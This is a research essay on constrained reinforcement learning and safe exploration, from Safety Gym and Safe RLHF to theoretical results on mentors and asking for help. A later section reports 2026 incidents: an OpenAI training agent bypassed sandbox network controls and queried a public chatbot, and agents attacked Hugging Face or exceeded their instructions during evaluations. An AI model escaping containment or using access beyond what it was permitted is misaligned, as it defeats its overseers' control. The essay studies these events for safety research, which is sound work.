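The main objection Ray and colleagues reported to their own proposal is that constrained RL is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". Constrained RL needs a cost function, which somebody has to write. Alignment researchers already worry that a badly written reward will produce an agent that does the wrong thing, and constrained RL keeps the reward while adding another function that can be just as wrong.

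### A cost function that leaves out spills

Suppose a robot is carrying hot soup from the kitchen to the table, and a chair is in its way. It has three ways to get past.

| Way past the chair | Reward | Collisions | Spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brush against it | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Swerve around it | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Slow down and edge round | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Trained on reward alone, the robot brushes against the chair. Its owner dislikes this, so she gives each collision a cost of 1 and sets the limit at zero. The robot now swerves and spills soup on the floor on every trip, but its measured cost is zero. The Lagrangian method can't help, because it increases the penalty only when the cost exceeds the limit. If the owner adds a cost for spills, the robot slows down, but she has to anticipate spills to do this.

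The robot spilled nothing before she added the constraint. Ray and colleagues mention that hand-written specifications can fail to penalise unsafe behaviour or can accidentally encourage it. Here a single omission does both. This is a specification problem in the terms of *AI Safety Gridworlds*.

The critique is correct that constraints only move the alignment problem. But moving a problem can still be progress if it becomes easier to solve, so the defence of constrained RL depends on whether constraints make the alignment problem easier.

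### What Ray and colleagues answered, and what they only conjectured

Ray and colleagues first answered that people can supply the cost. By 2019 researchers had several methods for learning a reward from human judgements, for example by asking which of two behaviours a person prefers, and the same methods can learn a cost. Ray and colleagues presented this as straightforward, and it is hard to dispute, since a cost is also just a number attached to behaviour. But if the cost comes from human judgements, the hard part is finding out what people object to, and alignment researchers were already working on that. Constrained RL then contributes something of its own only if keeping the prohibitions separate from the reward is useful.

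Ray and colleagues conjectured that separating safety requirements from the reward would make the requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and that agents would meet them more reliably. They reasoned that an algorithm usually needs less data when it exploits the structure of a problem, and that the division between things to do and things not to do is one such structure. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling widgets is little help in teaching it to assemble doodads.

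The example is appealing partly because its rule is written as a sentence, and learned cost functions usually aren't. A network trained in the widget factory may have learned to keep the arm away from orange vests rather than people, and would then fail to protect a worker who took the vest off. This is the same problem as Hubinger's green arrow, except that it involves a prohibition rather than a goal. Some tasks also need a different rule, since a robot that lifts patients out of bed has to touch them.

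So the conjecture needs experiments, which Ray and colleagues left to future work. They described a suitable one, which would train an agent in one environment, change the task but not the safety requirements, and check whether the agent still meets them. They worried that the agent would forget what it had learned earlier while learning the new task.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Two years before Safety Gym, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried in *Trial without Error* (2017) to derive prohibitions from a person's decisions instead of written rules. They counted an action as catastrophic if the human overseer found it unacceptable under any circumstances. The overseer watched a slowed-down video game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect, and penalized the agent. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on these decisions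 took over the blocking, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The prohibitions were simple: agents could not move the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot their own barriers in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner. An overseer could prevent any of these at the last moment without being good at the game. Agents committed more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. With an overseer, they committed none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well, while their death rate in Road Runner fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

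The Road Runner failure is good evidence for the critics. An agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early version of the blocking network stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the coyote. The network didn't classify this as dangerous, presumably because that part of the screen looks different from the rest, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The reward had led the agent to exploit a gap in what the network had learned to block, rather than a mistake in a hand-written cost function.

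The researchers needed only 20 minutes to correct wrong labels among 20,000 training frames, and retraining cut the death rate by a factor of 20. But they knew something was wrong only because the agent had already died many times.

The results in Pong better support Ray and colleagues' position. The same network blocked every catastrophe by several other agents, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. The learned prohibition therefore transferred, although between agents in one game and not between tasks. The network also kept blocking catastrophes when the agent forgot what it had learned. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of trying a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. For comparison, the researchers trained an agent with a huge penalty for each catastrophe but no blocking, and it never stopped causing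 them.

Saunders and colleagues doubted that the scheme would scale, because of the human time C that it takes:

$$C = t \times \rho \times N = 0.8\text{ s} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one frame, N is the number of example catastrophes the network needs to learn the prohibition, and ρ is the number of frames per attempted catastrophe. The values are for Pong, where an untrained agent often attempted catastrophes. A person has to watch a more careful agent for longer to find the same number of examples. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000, and the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days to collect.

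Researchers are still trying to reduce this labour. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a system for training physical robots, has an intervention agent that learns alongside the robot's policy. The agent learns when to step in, what to do instead and when to hand back control, and a human can still take over as a backstop. This should save people a lot of watching, but a learned overseer can have gaps of its own, like the one in the corner of the Road Runner screen.

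### Labels for behaviour that never happened

The gap in the Road Runner example came to light when the agent died. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) looked for such gaps in hypothetical behaviours instead, the method mentioned in the discussion of Hubinger's essay. The system first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then uses the model to generate imaginary behaviours, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.

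The system composes four kinds of behaviour to show the user: those it is least sure how to rate, those it rates highest, those it rates lowest, and those unlike any it has shown before. The highly rated ones bear most directly on the critique because, if the system wrongly rates some trick as excellent, the user sees the trick before a trained agent would exploit it.

In a navigation test, the agent trained from a corner far from a trap and was then tested from the opposite corner, close to it. The learned model identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents that could ask users only about places they had visited never learned about the trap and failed 75% of the time. However, the users were simulated by programs that always had the right label. The system also learned its model of the environment from random movements, so a real robot could come to harm at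 that stage.

The result also does less for Ray and colleagues' conjecture than one might expect, because Reddy and colleagues put the prohibition into the reward:

$$\hat{R} = p_{\text{good}}R_{\text{good}} + p_{\text{neutral}}R_{\text{neutral}} + p_{\text{unsafe}}R_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

Each p is the model's probability for that label, and each R is a number fixed in advance. There is no separate cost function or cost limit. Ray and colleagues argued against this kind of fixed penalty, but it worked here. The task stayed the same between training and test, and only the starting point changed.

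In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the programs with paid contractors and the flat map with a three-dimensional arena where the agent had to collect apples without falling off the edge. The contractors spent 160 hours moving around the arena, with instructions to stay safe, and another 10 hours rating imagined video clips. A standard RL agent fell at least 900 times before it learned not to. The new method had between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events, and the contractors caused all of those that happened in training. This safety came with lower performance, as the agent ate two of the three apples on average while the standard agent ate all three.

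Rahtz and colleagues still used a single learned reward. They wrote that a comparison with a learned constraint function would be invaluable, so in 2022 this line of work had not tested the conjecture. They also made clear that the alignment problem had moved to human judgement, because their method assumes that a person can recognise an unsafe state, or at least a state close to one. They thought this assumption was reasonable for current tasks but perhaps too strong for future systems, which might tamper with their own reward in ways that nobody notices.

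### Separate reward and cost models for language models

The closest test of the conjecture involved language models. Developers often train these by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and RL then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Comparing answers can be confusing when people want them to be both helpful and harmless. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

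Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harm separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones. They then used the Lagrangian method to raise the reward while holding down the average cost. They put Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, through three rounds of this training. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find new prompts that made it misbehave.

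Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model was also more helpful, leading by 364 Elo points in human ratings, which corresponds to winning about nine in ten comparisons.

Two further results offer some evidence that the separation itself helped. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. This supports the idea that prohibitions are easier to learn on their own, though the gain of about five points on safety is modest. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and the middle values of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier, with GPT-4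 as the judge. This is consistent with the expectation that agents would meet a separate constraint more reliably. Neither result concerns transfer to new tasks.

The critique still applies, because Dai and colleagues fixed 14 categories of harm beforehand, and the crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The constraint doesn't cover a harm outside the list, which was also the problem with the spilled soup. The cost model also makes mistakes within the list, and it misclassified about 14% of answers in test data pooled from all three rounds.

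There is another weakness in how the constraint handles averages. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to be harmless, but they settled for a limit on the average cost because RL can't easily guarantee the stricter condition. In Safety Gym a safe step simply costs nothing. Here a harmless answer has a negative cost, so it earns credit. With the limit at zero, nine answers at −2 each would pay for a tenth at +18:

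$$\frac{9 \times (-2) + 18}{10} = 0.$$

Developers can require a lower average to leave a margin. Although the final 2.45% suggests that the model did not exploit the use of an average much, the formalism permits it to do so.

### Constrained language models in 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly takes the separation of reward and cost for granted and tries to fix other parts of the approach. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several attempts. HC-RLHF requires the model to meet the cost limit with high statistical confidence. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning instead of RL. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

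Researchers also have not settled whether the penalty should adjust itself. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes Dai and colleagues' method as alignment formulated as constrained RL, but proposes a fixed penalty. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot controllers that work from camera images and written instructions, uses an adjustable penalty, arguing that a fixed one depends too much on a hand-picked weight and can still favour high-reward behaviour that exceeds the cost budget. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) also keeps the adjustable multiplier, in models that handle both images and text.

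*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Dai and colleagues' objective standard and uses the reward and cost models they released. It trains a language model of only 70 million parameters, about a hundredth of the size of the cost model that scores it. That scale is reasonable for testing an optimisation method, but the results reveal little about the largest current systems. Reusing the cost model is a kind of transfer, but the reward model was reused too, so the experiment is no evidence that prohibitions transfer better than goals.

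*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) addresses the critique more directly. It argues that current methods, including RLHF, often fail to guarantee that a model keeps to its constraints outside its training conditions. Its framework first infers the constraints from good and bad examples and states them in natural language. People can therefore read the constraints and notice what they leave out, which they can't do with a numerical cost model.

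### Constraints as part of the objective

In his exchange with Shah, Hubinger said he would generally count constraints as part of the objective, only specified slightly differently. On this view, constrained optimisation seems closer to outer alignment, the work of giving a system a training objective that matches what people want, than to safe exploration. He allowed that it also has a safe exploration component, to the extent that it restricts across-episode exploration.

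"Slightly" is a bit too strong, since no fixed penalty could make the delivery robot's mixture of routes its only best policy. But the soup robot example supports his main point. When the owner adds spills to the cost function, she changes what counts as doing the job well without making the robot any better at balancing soup.

If, as critics argue, constrained RL moves the alignment problem into the cost function, then people who work out what belongs in the cost function are working on alignment. Critics can fairly object that these people haven't solved the problem, but it is harder to argue that they are working on something else.

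Shah had pointed out in the same exchange that Safety Gym makes two separate proposals. The first is to use both a reward and constraints to specify what an agent should do, and the second is to count violations throughout training. Researchers can adopt either without the other, and the experiments above include both cases.

| Work | Source of the prohibition | Separate cost with a limit | Prevents harm during learning |
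|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | A written cost function | Yes | In part |
| Saunders and colleagues | A person who blocks actions | No | Yes, in two of three games |
| Reddy and colleagues | Labels for imagined behaviour | No | Yes, once the environment model exists |
| Dai and colleagues | Human judgements in 14 categories | Yes | Not an aim |

Only crowdworkers and researchers read the harmful answers a language model produces in training, so Dai and colleagues had little reason to limit harm during learning. They used constrained RL to decide what the finished model should do, which is alignment work in both the narrow and the broad sense, if a language model can be said to try to do anything. Saunders and colleagues wanted to avoid catastrophes from the first frame of training onward, which did not require a cost limit. Their work is plainly safe exploration, and the argument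 that avoiding mistakes is a capability applies to it more naturally than to Dai and colleagues' method, which learns what people object to.

An algorithm that only keeps closer to a given cost limit is nearer to reliability work, even though it uses the same mathematics as Dai and colleagues. Most of the algorithms tested on Safety Gym work this way, because they take the cost function as the designer wrote it, even if the designer forgot to penalise something such as breaking a vase.

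## Harm that cannot be undone during learning

A designer who forgot to penalise broken vases can add them to the cost function after the robot breaks one, and retrain it. But if the mistake wrecks the only robot or kills a person, retraining cannot undo the harm. This is the strongest reason for calling safe exploration a safety problem, because it applies whatever the agent is trying to do, and even an agent with exactly the right goals may have to take a fatal action to learn that it is fatal.

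### The assumption that every mistake is recoverable

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning rules out fatal steps by assumption. The usual assumption, which Moldovan and Abbeel rejected, is ergodicity, meaning that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Other work gets the same effect by returning the agent to a starting position after each episode. Under either assumption, trying everything is a sound way to learn, since a bad try does limited harm and the agent has all the time it needs to recover.

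Physical robots violate the assumption in ordinary ways. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table while learning and needs outside help before it can continue, which is a nuisance rather than a disaster. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, his research agenda at UC Berkeley, Benjamin Plaut prefers to call serious errors "irreparable" rather than "irreversible", because people can adequately repair some things they can't reverse.

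*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent must choose between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other leads to 0 forever. The agent has no information about which is which. Either action could be the one it needs to take or the one it needs to avoid, so no method of choosing is better than tossing a coin. This challenges the view that exploring safely is just learning competently, because the agent has to choose before it has anything to learn from.

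### An agent that has to try everything

In June 2020, Cohen, Catt and Hutter, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved something bleaker about agents that explore very thoroughly. They considered agents that meet a standard with the name strong asymptotic optimality. In every environment that a computer could simulate, the value of such an agent's policy must approach the best possible value:

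$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}.$$

Here ν is the environment and h is the agent's history before time t. V^π is the expected future reward under the agent's policy π, with later rewards discounted, and V* is the highest such value any policy could achieve from the same point. Both values are measured from the agent's current position, so if it has fallen into a pit where every action earns nothing, V* is also zero and the agent counts as optimal.

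The theorem assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, which Cohen and his co-authors called the No Heaven assumption. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to get itself destroyed, which they called incapacitation.

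The proof relies on a possibility that the agent can never dismiss. Say it has pulled a certain lever 50 times and regretted it every time. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, except that in this environment the fifty-first pull brings maximal reward forever. An agent that stopped at 50 would do badly there, and the standard covers every computable environment, so the agent has to pull again. The same argument applies after 51 pulls, and after any other number. So the agent tries every course of action infinitely often, as long as the occasion for it keeps coming up. If one of them has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most

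$$(1-\varepsilon)^n,$$

which goes to zero, for the same reason that the robot on the ledge is sure to fall in the end.

One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it and worried that he might be missing out, and the standard of asymptotic optimality would have required him to try.

The event in the theorem could be a bystander's death rather than the agent's destruction, provided the agent's observations would reveal the death. The theorem applies even if the reward ignores that death. This result comes closer than any other in this literature to showing that dangerous exploration is a problem whatever the agent's aims.

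However, the theorem applies only to agents that meet its standard, and no factory robot does. Epsilon-greedy exploration, for instance, meets it only in a much more restricted set of environments. The theorem also puts no limit on when the disaster will happen. And incapacitation can be a good outcome. Cohen and colleagues admit that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. A solid guard rail along the ledge would likewise make it impossible for the robot to fall, which its owner would want.

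What the theorem does undermine is the hope that the problem will fade as learners improve. An agent can escape the result by giving up the standard, and Cohen and colleagues show why that can be sensible. Suppose one button always pays 0.5. A second button pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 per press from then on. There is a 1 in 4 chance that it pays from the start and an even chance that it never will. If the agent discounts the future by 10% per step, testing the second button once at the start has an average value per step of

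$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

against 0.5 for never testing it, so the test is worth making. If the agent presses the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay has risen to 102/103, and another test is worth at most 0.455. An agent that maximises expected reward now leaves the button alone. It may miss a fortune that begins at step 1,000, and for that reason it isn't asymptotically optimal.

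### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. At each step, Mentee either takes the action it expects to yield the most reward or lets the mentor choose. It starts with a probability for every environment and every mentor policy it considers possible, and revises these probabilities as it goes.

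Mentee decides when to defer by estimating how much it would learn. The information it gains from a stretch of mentoring h′ is

$$IG(h'|h) = \sum_{\nu,\pi} w(\nu,\pi|h,h') \log \frac{w(\nu,\pi|h,h')}{w(\nu,\pi|h)},$$

where w is the probability that Mentee gives to an environment ν together with a mentor policy π. If the stretch leaves those probabilities unchanged, the gain is zero. Mentee works out the gain it expects from stretches of every length, and the larger the gains, the more likely it is to defer.

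If the true environment and the mentor's real policy are among those Mentee considers, and its planning horizon doesn't keep growing, then its probability of deferring goes to zero and in the long run it earns at least as much as the mentor would. The probability goes to zero because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can't go on expecting to learn a fixed amount forever.

These guarantees are modest, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. They require a mentor who won't cause the disaster, and they cover only the steps on which Mentee explores. On a step meant to exploit what it has learned, Mentee could still generalise badly and walk into a trap. "There is no guarantee of the agent's safety on the whole," they write. That is a large concession for anyone who cares about how the agent behaves and not just how it explores.

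They compared this approach with letting a person block dangerous actions, as Saunders and colleagues did in Atari games, and thought blocking was better wherever the person can recognise the danger as it arises. They argued for a mentor because people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply by never doing anything so odd, and might not see the danger if an agent proposed one.

The full version of Mentee is incomputable, so a test on a ten-by-ten board used an approximation. Each cell had a probability of 0.2 of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. On average over 20 runs, it earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. All the knowledge of where the traps were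 came from the mentor, so the test is evidence that an agent can make good use of such knowledge even when its teacher is otherwise aimless.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut's work also relies on a mentor but drops the beliefs about every possible world. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the payoff on each step is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe. The agent's overall chance of avoiding one is the product of these payoffs, and its regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and its own:

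$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

Here x is the situation, π^m(x) is what the mentor would do in it, y is what the agent does and μ is the payoff. The goal is for R to go to zero as the number of steps T grows. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average loss per step go to zero, which is far weaker. A low error rate, such as 1,000 errors in a million steps, is not enough if a single error is fatal.

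Access to a mentor is not enough by itself to keep an agent safe. Suppose situations fall into 10,000 unrelated kinds, each with its own safe action, and the agent asks the mentor about only 100 of them. Over a million steps, it has to guess nearly all the time. Even if a wrong guess is fatal only once in 40,000 times on average, the agent's chance of surviving is about 4 in a million, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived. Plaut and colleagues proved more generally that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is almost sure to cause a catastrophe.

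They escape it by assuming that advice carries over between similar situations, which they call local generalisation:

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

If the agent does in situation x what the mentor advised for x′, the added risk is at most L times the distance between x and x′. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot. The agent must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in a world without catastrophes.

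The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and picks a policy according to the weights. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has ever chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. If not, it asks. Learning from the answers makes mistakes rare, and the check makes each remaining mistake cheap. Together these give the bound

$$E[R_T] \in O\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)} \log T\right),$$

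where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation, d measures how complex the class of policies is, and σ is larger when new situations are spread more evenly. The whole expression goes to zero as T grows, and so does the fraction of steps on which the agent asks.

The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn reward, with no resets. It compares the agent with the mentor, each following its own path from the same start. If the mentor picks the good action in the two-action example and the agent picks the bad one, the agent's regret is nearly the maximum, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent in the same position would count as a success. Whether learning well includes avoiding traps therefore depends on which measure one uses.

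The price is a lot of questions. The bound on their number grows as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

Ignoring the other factors, this allows about 32,000 questions in a million steps if one number describes the situation, about 530,000 if describing it takes ten numbers, and about 930,000 if it takes a hundred. A camera image takes many thousands of numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and point out that it also needs a perfect way of telling whether a situation is new.

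Existing methods fall far short of that. Plaut's agenda describes tests with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the testers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall, much like Hubinger's agent that had learned to seek green arrows. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. Two simple rules did somewhat better, one of which was to ask whenever no action was clearly the best.

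An agent without a mentor can still be cautious by falling back on an action it knows is safe. Plaut and a co-author proved that an agent can learn this way if it explores only situations close to those it already handles well and gradually expands from there. The proof assumes that danger increases gradually with unfamiliarity, so it doesn't cover a hidden crevasse, which would also defeat Turchetta and colleagues' rover. Plaut also reports a test of caution in 12 language models, which carried out 144 simulated tasks with software tools. Telling the models to quit when they couldn't rule out harm raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness score by 0.03. He notes that a plain instruction to be careful might have done as well.

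All of this assumes that the agent is willing to ask for help. Plaut grants that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He answers that the method belongs in training, where designers would make the agent uncertain about its true objective and so give it a reason to ask. That may work, but it makes the remedy depend on the agent's aims, and irreparable harm during learning is a problem whatever those aims are.

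### Simulators and sealed environments

A critic can accept the mathematics and still consider the problem engineering rather than alignment. The critic can argue that no mistake in training is irreparable if developers train the agent in a simulator or a sealed environment. The remaining work is then to build a good simulator and a strong seal, which requires no more alignment theory than building a blast wall at a chemical plant.

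Plaut and colleagues reply that sufficiently general agents will face real-world situations that did not occur in any laboratory. This is surely true, but it only partly answers the critic. If the agent stopped learning before deployment, its errors in those situations are failures to generalise, and better exploration during training may not have prevented them. The reply is much stronger for agents that keep learning after deployment.

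Another answer is that the isolation may fail. OpenAI trains and tests some of its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a model's actions can affect. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in one of the company's training runs got outside its permitted environment on 20 September 2026. OpenAI had not meant it to have access to the live internet. When the agent's searches for a task failed, it found a gap in the network controls and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

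The agent's behaviour is hard to explain by ignorance alone, since it kept looking for a way out after the controls had blocked its first direct attempt. OpenAI denied that the reward was at fault, saying it "already correctly penalised this behaviour". The clearest cause was weak containment, because OpenAI had judged the run safe on the assumption that the model couldn't reach the internet. OpenAI classed the behaviour as misalignment, a term it uses for getting around restrictions or pursuing goals beyond reasonable expectations. It doesn't call the incident a failure of safe exploration in the statements that Business Standard quotes.

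The label would still fit fairly well. An agent learns from a correct penalty only after doing what it penalises, and here the agent did it on a live network. Probing the network to find out what was possible was also exploration within an episode, in Hubinger's sense. But a correct penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned the right aim, so OpenAI's classification may be correct too. According to the reports, the harm was slight and could be repaired. The incident is evidence that a sealed environment can leak while an agent is learning, but nobody has shown that such a leak did lasting damage.

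OpenAI's response was largely engineering, which supports the critic. It added two independent layers of blocking and set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, and training resumed on 1 October after repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of the weaknesses had let agents reach the live internet, though OpenAI said in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* that it had found no route they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Earlier in the year, after a two-week pause in some of its RL training, OpenAI had written that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Containment that must get stronger as agents improve is still engineering,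 but it is also safety work, so the critic's argument counts only against calling it alignment.

Several better-known incidents of 2026 happened during evaluations, which measure what a model does without necessarily teaching it anything. An escape from an evaluation shows that containment was weak, but it is not harm caused by learning through trial and error. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face took place during a cybersecurity evaluation. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta in which models got into real organisations also happened during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest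 models after agents probed US government sites*, connects the September pause with different incidents, in which agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Those count as harm during learning only if the agents were in training at the time.

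## How researchers classified this work before GPT-3

Researchers who surveyed AI safety between 2016 and early 2020 usually included safe exploration. They seldom grouped it with the problem of giving a system the right goals, and some doubted that it would matter much for very advanced AI. Their judgements are useful because they predate GPT-3, so the researchers couldn't have chosen their categories to suit a later argument about what had counted as alignment research.

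### Safe exploration on the early research agendas

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) give the most careful classification, in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The review compares nine lists of research problems. Six were published agendas, and the reviewers inferred the other three from an institution's recent papers.

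Safe exploration is on three of the nine lists: the 2016 list of accident problems, DeepMind's gridworlds, and the list inferred for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which had worried about superhuman AI for longer than most, left it off both of its lists, even though one was a 2016 agenda written specifically for machine learning. That agenda's eight problems included imitating humans and measuring an agent's impact.

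Everitt and colleagues then separated value specification, the problem of getting an AGI to work towards the right goals, from safe learning, which covers fatal mistakes that an AGI might make during its learning phase. They put safe exploration under safe learning. Everitt had also worked on the gridworlds paper, which classed safe exploration as a robustness problem. The newer heading fits that paper's island environment better, since it depends on when the harm happens and not on which scoring function is wrong.

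Their survey of solutions covers value specification in about four pages and safe learning in a single paragraph. For earlier work on safe exploration, they referred readers to a 2015 survey by García and Fernández. The paragraph's length is therefore a rough sign of how much of that literature they thought an audience interested in AGI needed to hear about, rather than of how much had been written.

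The example of an agent falling off a cliff appears under both value specification and safe learning. Under value specification, a person compares short video clips of an agent's behaviour and consistently rates the ones showing a fall below the others, so that the system learns to give falling a low reward. Under safe learning, a standard agent keeps jumping off the cliff while it trains. Solving the first problem doesn't solve the second, because the agent has to fall before a person can rate a clip of the fall. One of the remedies listed under safe learning has the same limitation. Lipton and colleagues (2016) train a danger detector on the agent's own catastrophes, which reduces the number of catastrophes but requires some to happen first.

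To explain why safe learning matters for AGI, they wrote that nobody wants one to set off all nuclear weapons "in a burst of curiosity late in its training phase". This is not a clear example of an agent that doesn't know better, because an AGI late in training would presumably know what nuclear weapons do. If it launched them anyway, it more likely didn't care, or its designers had rewarded curiosity too much, and both are problems with its goals. A better example would be an AGI that runs an experiment whose danger nobody has discovered yet.

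Everitt and colleagues said that there is not always a clear line between ideas for safe AGI and other AI developments, and that many works contribute to both. Their survey is therefore good evidence that they considered safe exploration part of AGI safety, but it does not show that safe exploration was something other than capability research.

The gridworlds paper has the most direct statement of intent from this period. Leike and colleagues wrote that, although their environments might look simple, they had chosen the problems with the safety of very powerful agents, such as AGI, in mind. They added that these long-term problems might be less relevant until such agents exist, and distinguished them from the short-term problem of deploying current systems safely.

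That settles what the designers intended for the suite as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about the island, the safe exploration environment, which it fits worst. An agent that behaves well only while its supervisor is watching becomes a concern once it is fairly capable, whereas a robot can wreck itself on its first day. Leike and colleagues also left out reward learning, scalable oversight and interpretability because these were harder to turn into gridworlds, and said that they didn't consider them unimportant. Including safe exploration therefore doesn't show that they ranked it above those three.

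### Reservations among alignment researchers

The Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's weekly research digest, highlighted Safety Gym in issue 76, two weeks after its release. Being highlighted doesn't show that the editors counted a work as alignment research, because the issue's other highlight was a method for training image classifiers. The opinions printed under the Safety Gym summary are better evidence of how the editors classified it.

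Flo, the contributor who summarised the paper, was excited about it and expected the ready-made environments and OpenAI's prestige to draw more machine-learning researchers into the subject. Flo shared the worry that constraints might only shift the burden of specification from the reward function to the cost function, but was somewhat optimistic because people often seem to think in terms of limits. For example, parents usually give a teenager a curfew rather than a penalty for each minute out late.

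Flo also hoped that constrained RL would produce more examples of a failure that alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy, in which an agent barred from one action finds the most similar action that is still allowed. The soup robot and the Road Runner agent both did this. If Flo was right, constrained RL could be useful to alignment research even where it fails, because each failure would be a small, reproducible example of a problem people had mostly discussed in the abstract.

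Shah was less enthusiastic in his own comment in the Alignment Newsletter, pointing out that trial and error can't reduce violations to zero without another source of information, typically an overseer. He also questioned how much this matters for long-term safety. He usually worried about an AI system that plots against people because it has different goals, rather than one that "doesn't know what we don't want it to do".

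Shah's reservation was about the priority of safe exploration. He didn't say that the problem would disappear in more capable systems or that the work was misclassified. He featured it prominently in an alignment newsletter and doubted its importance on the same page, so counting how often alignment researchers mentioned safe exploration would overstate how much they valued it.

He took much the same position a few weeks later in his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which selected from around 500 articles and linked to more than 300. The review lists "safe reinforcement learning" under robustness. Shah described avoiding mistakes during training either by learning people's preferences about hypothetical behaviour that the agent never carries out, or by setting constraints and ensuring that the agent rarely or never violates them.

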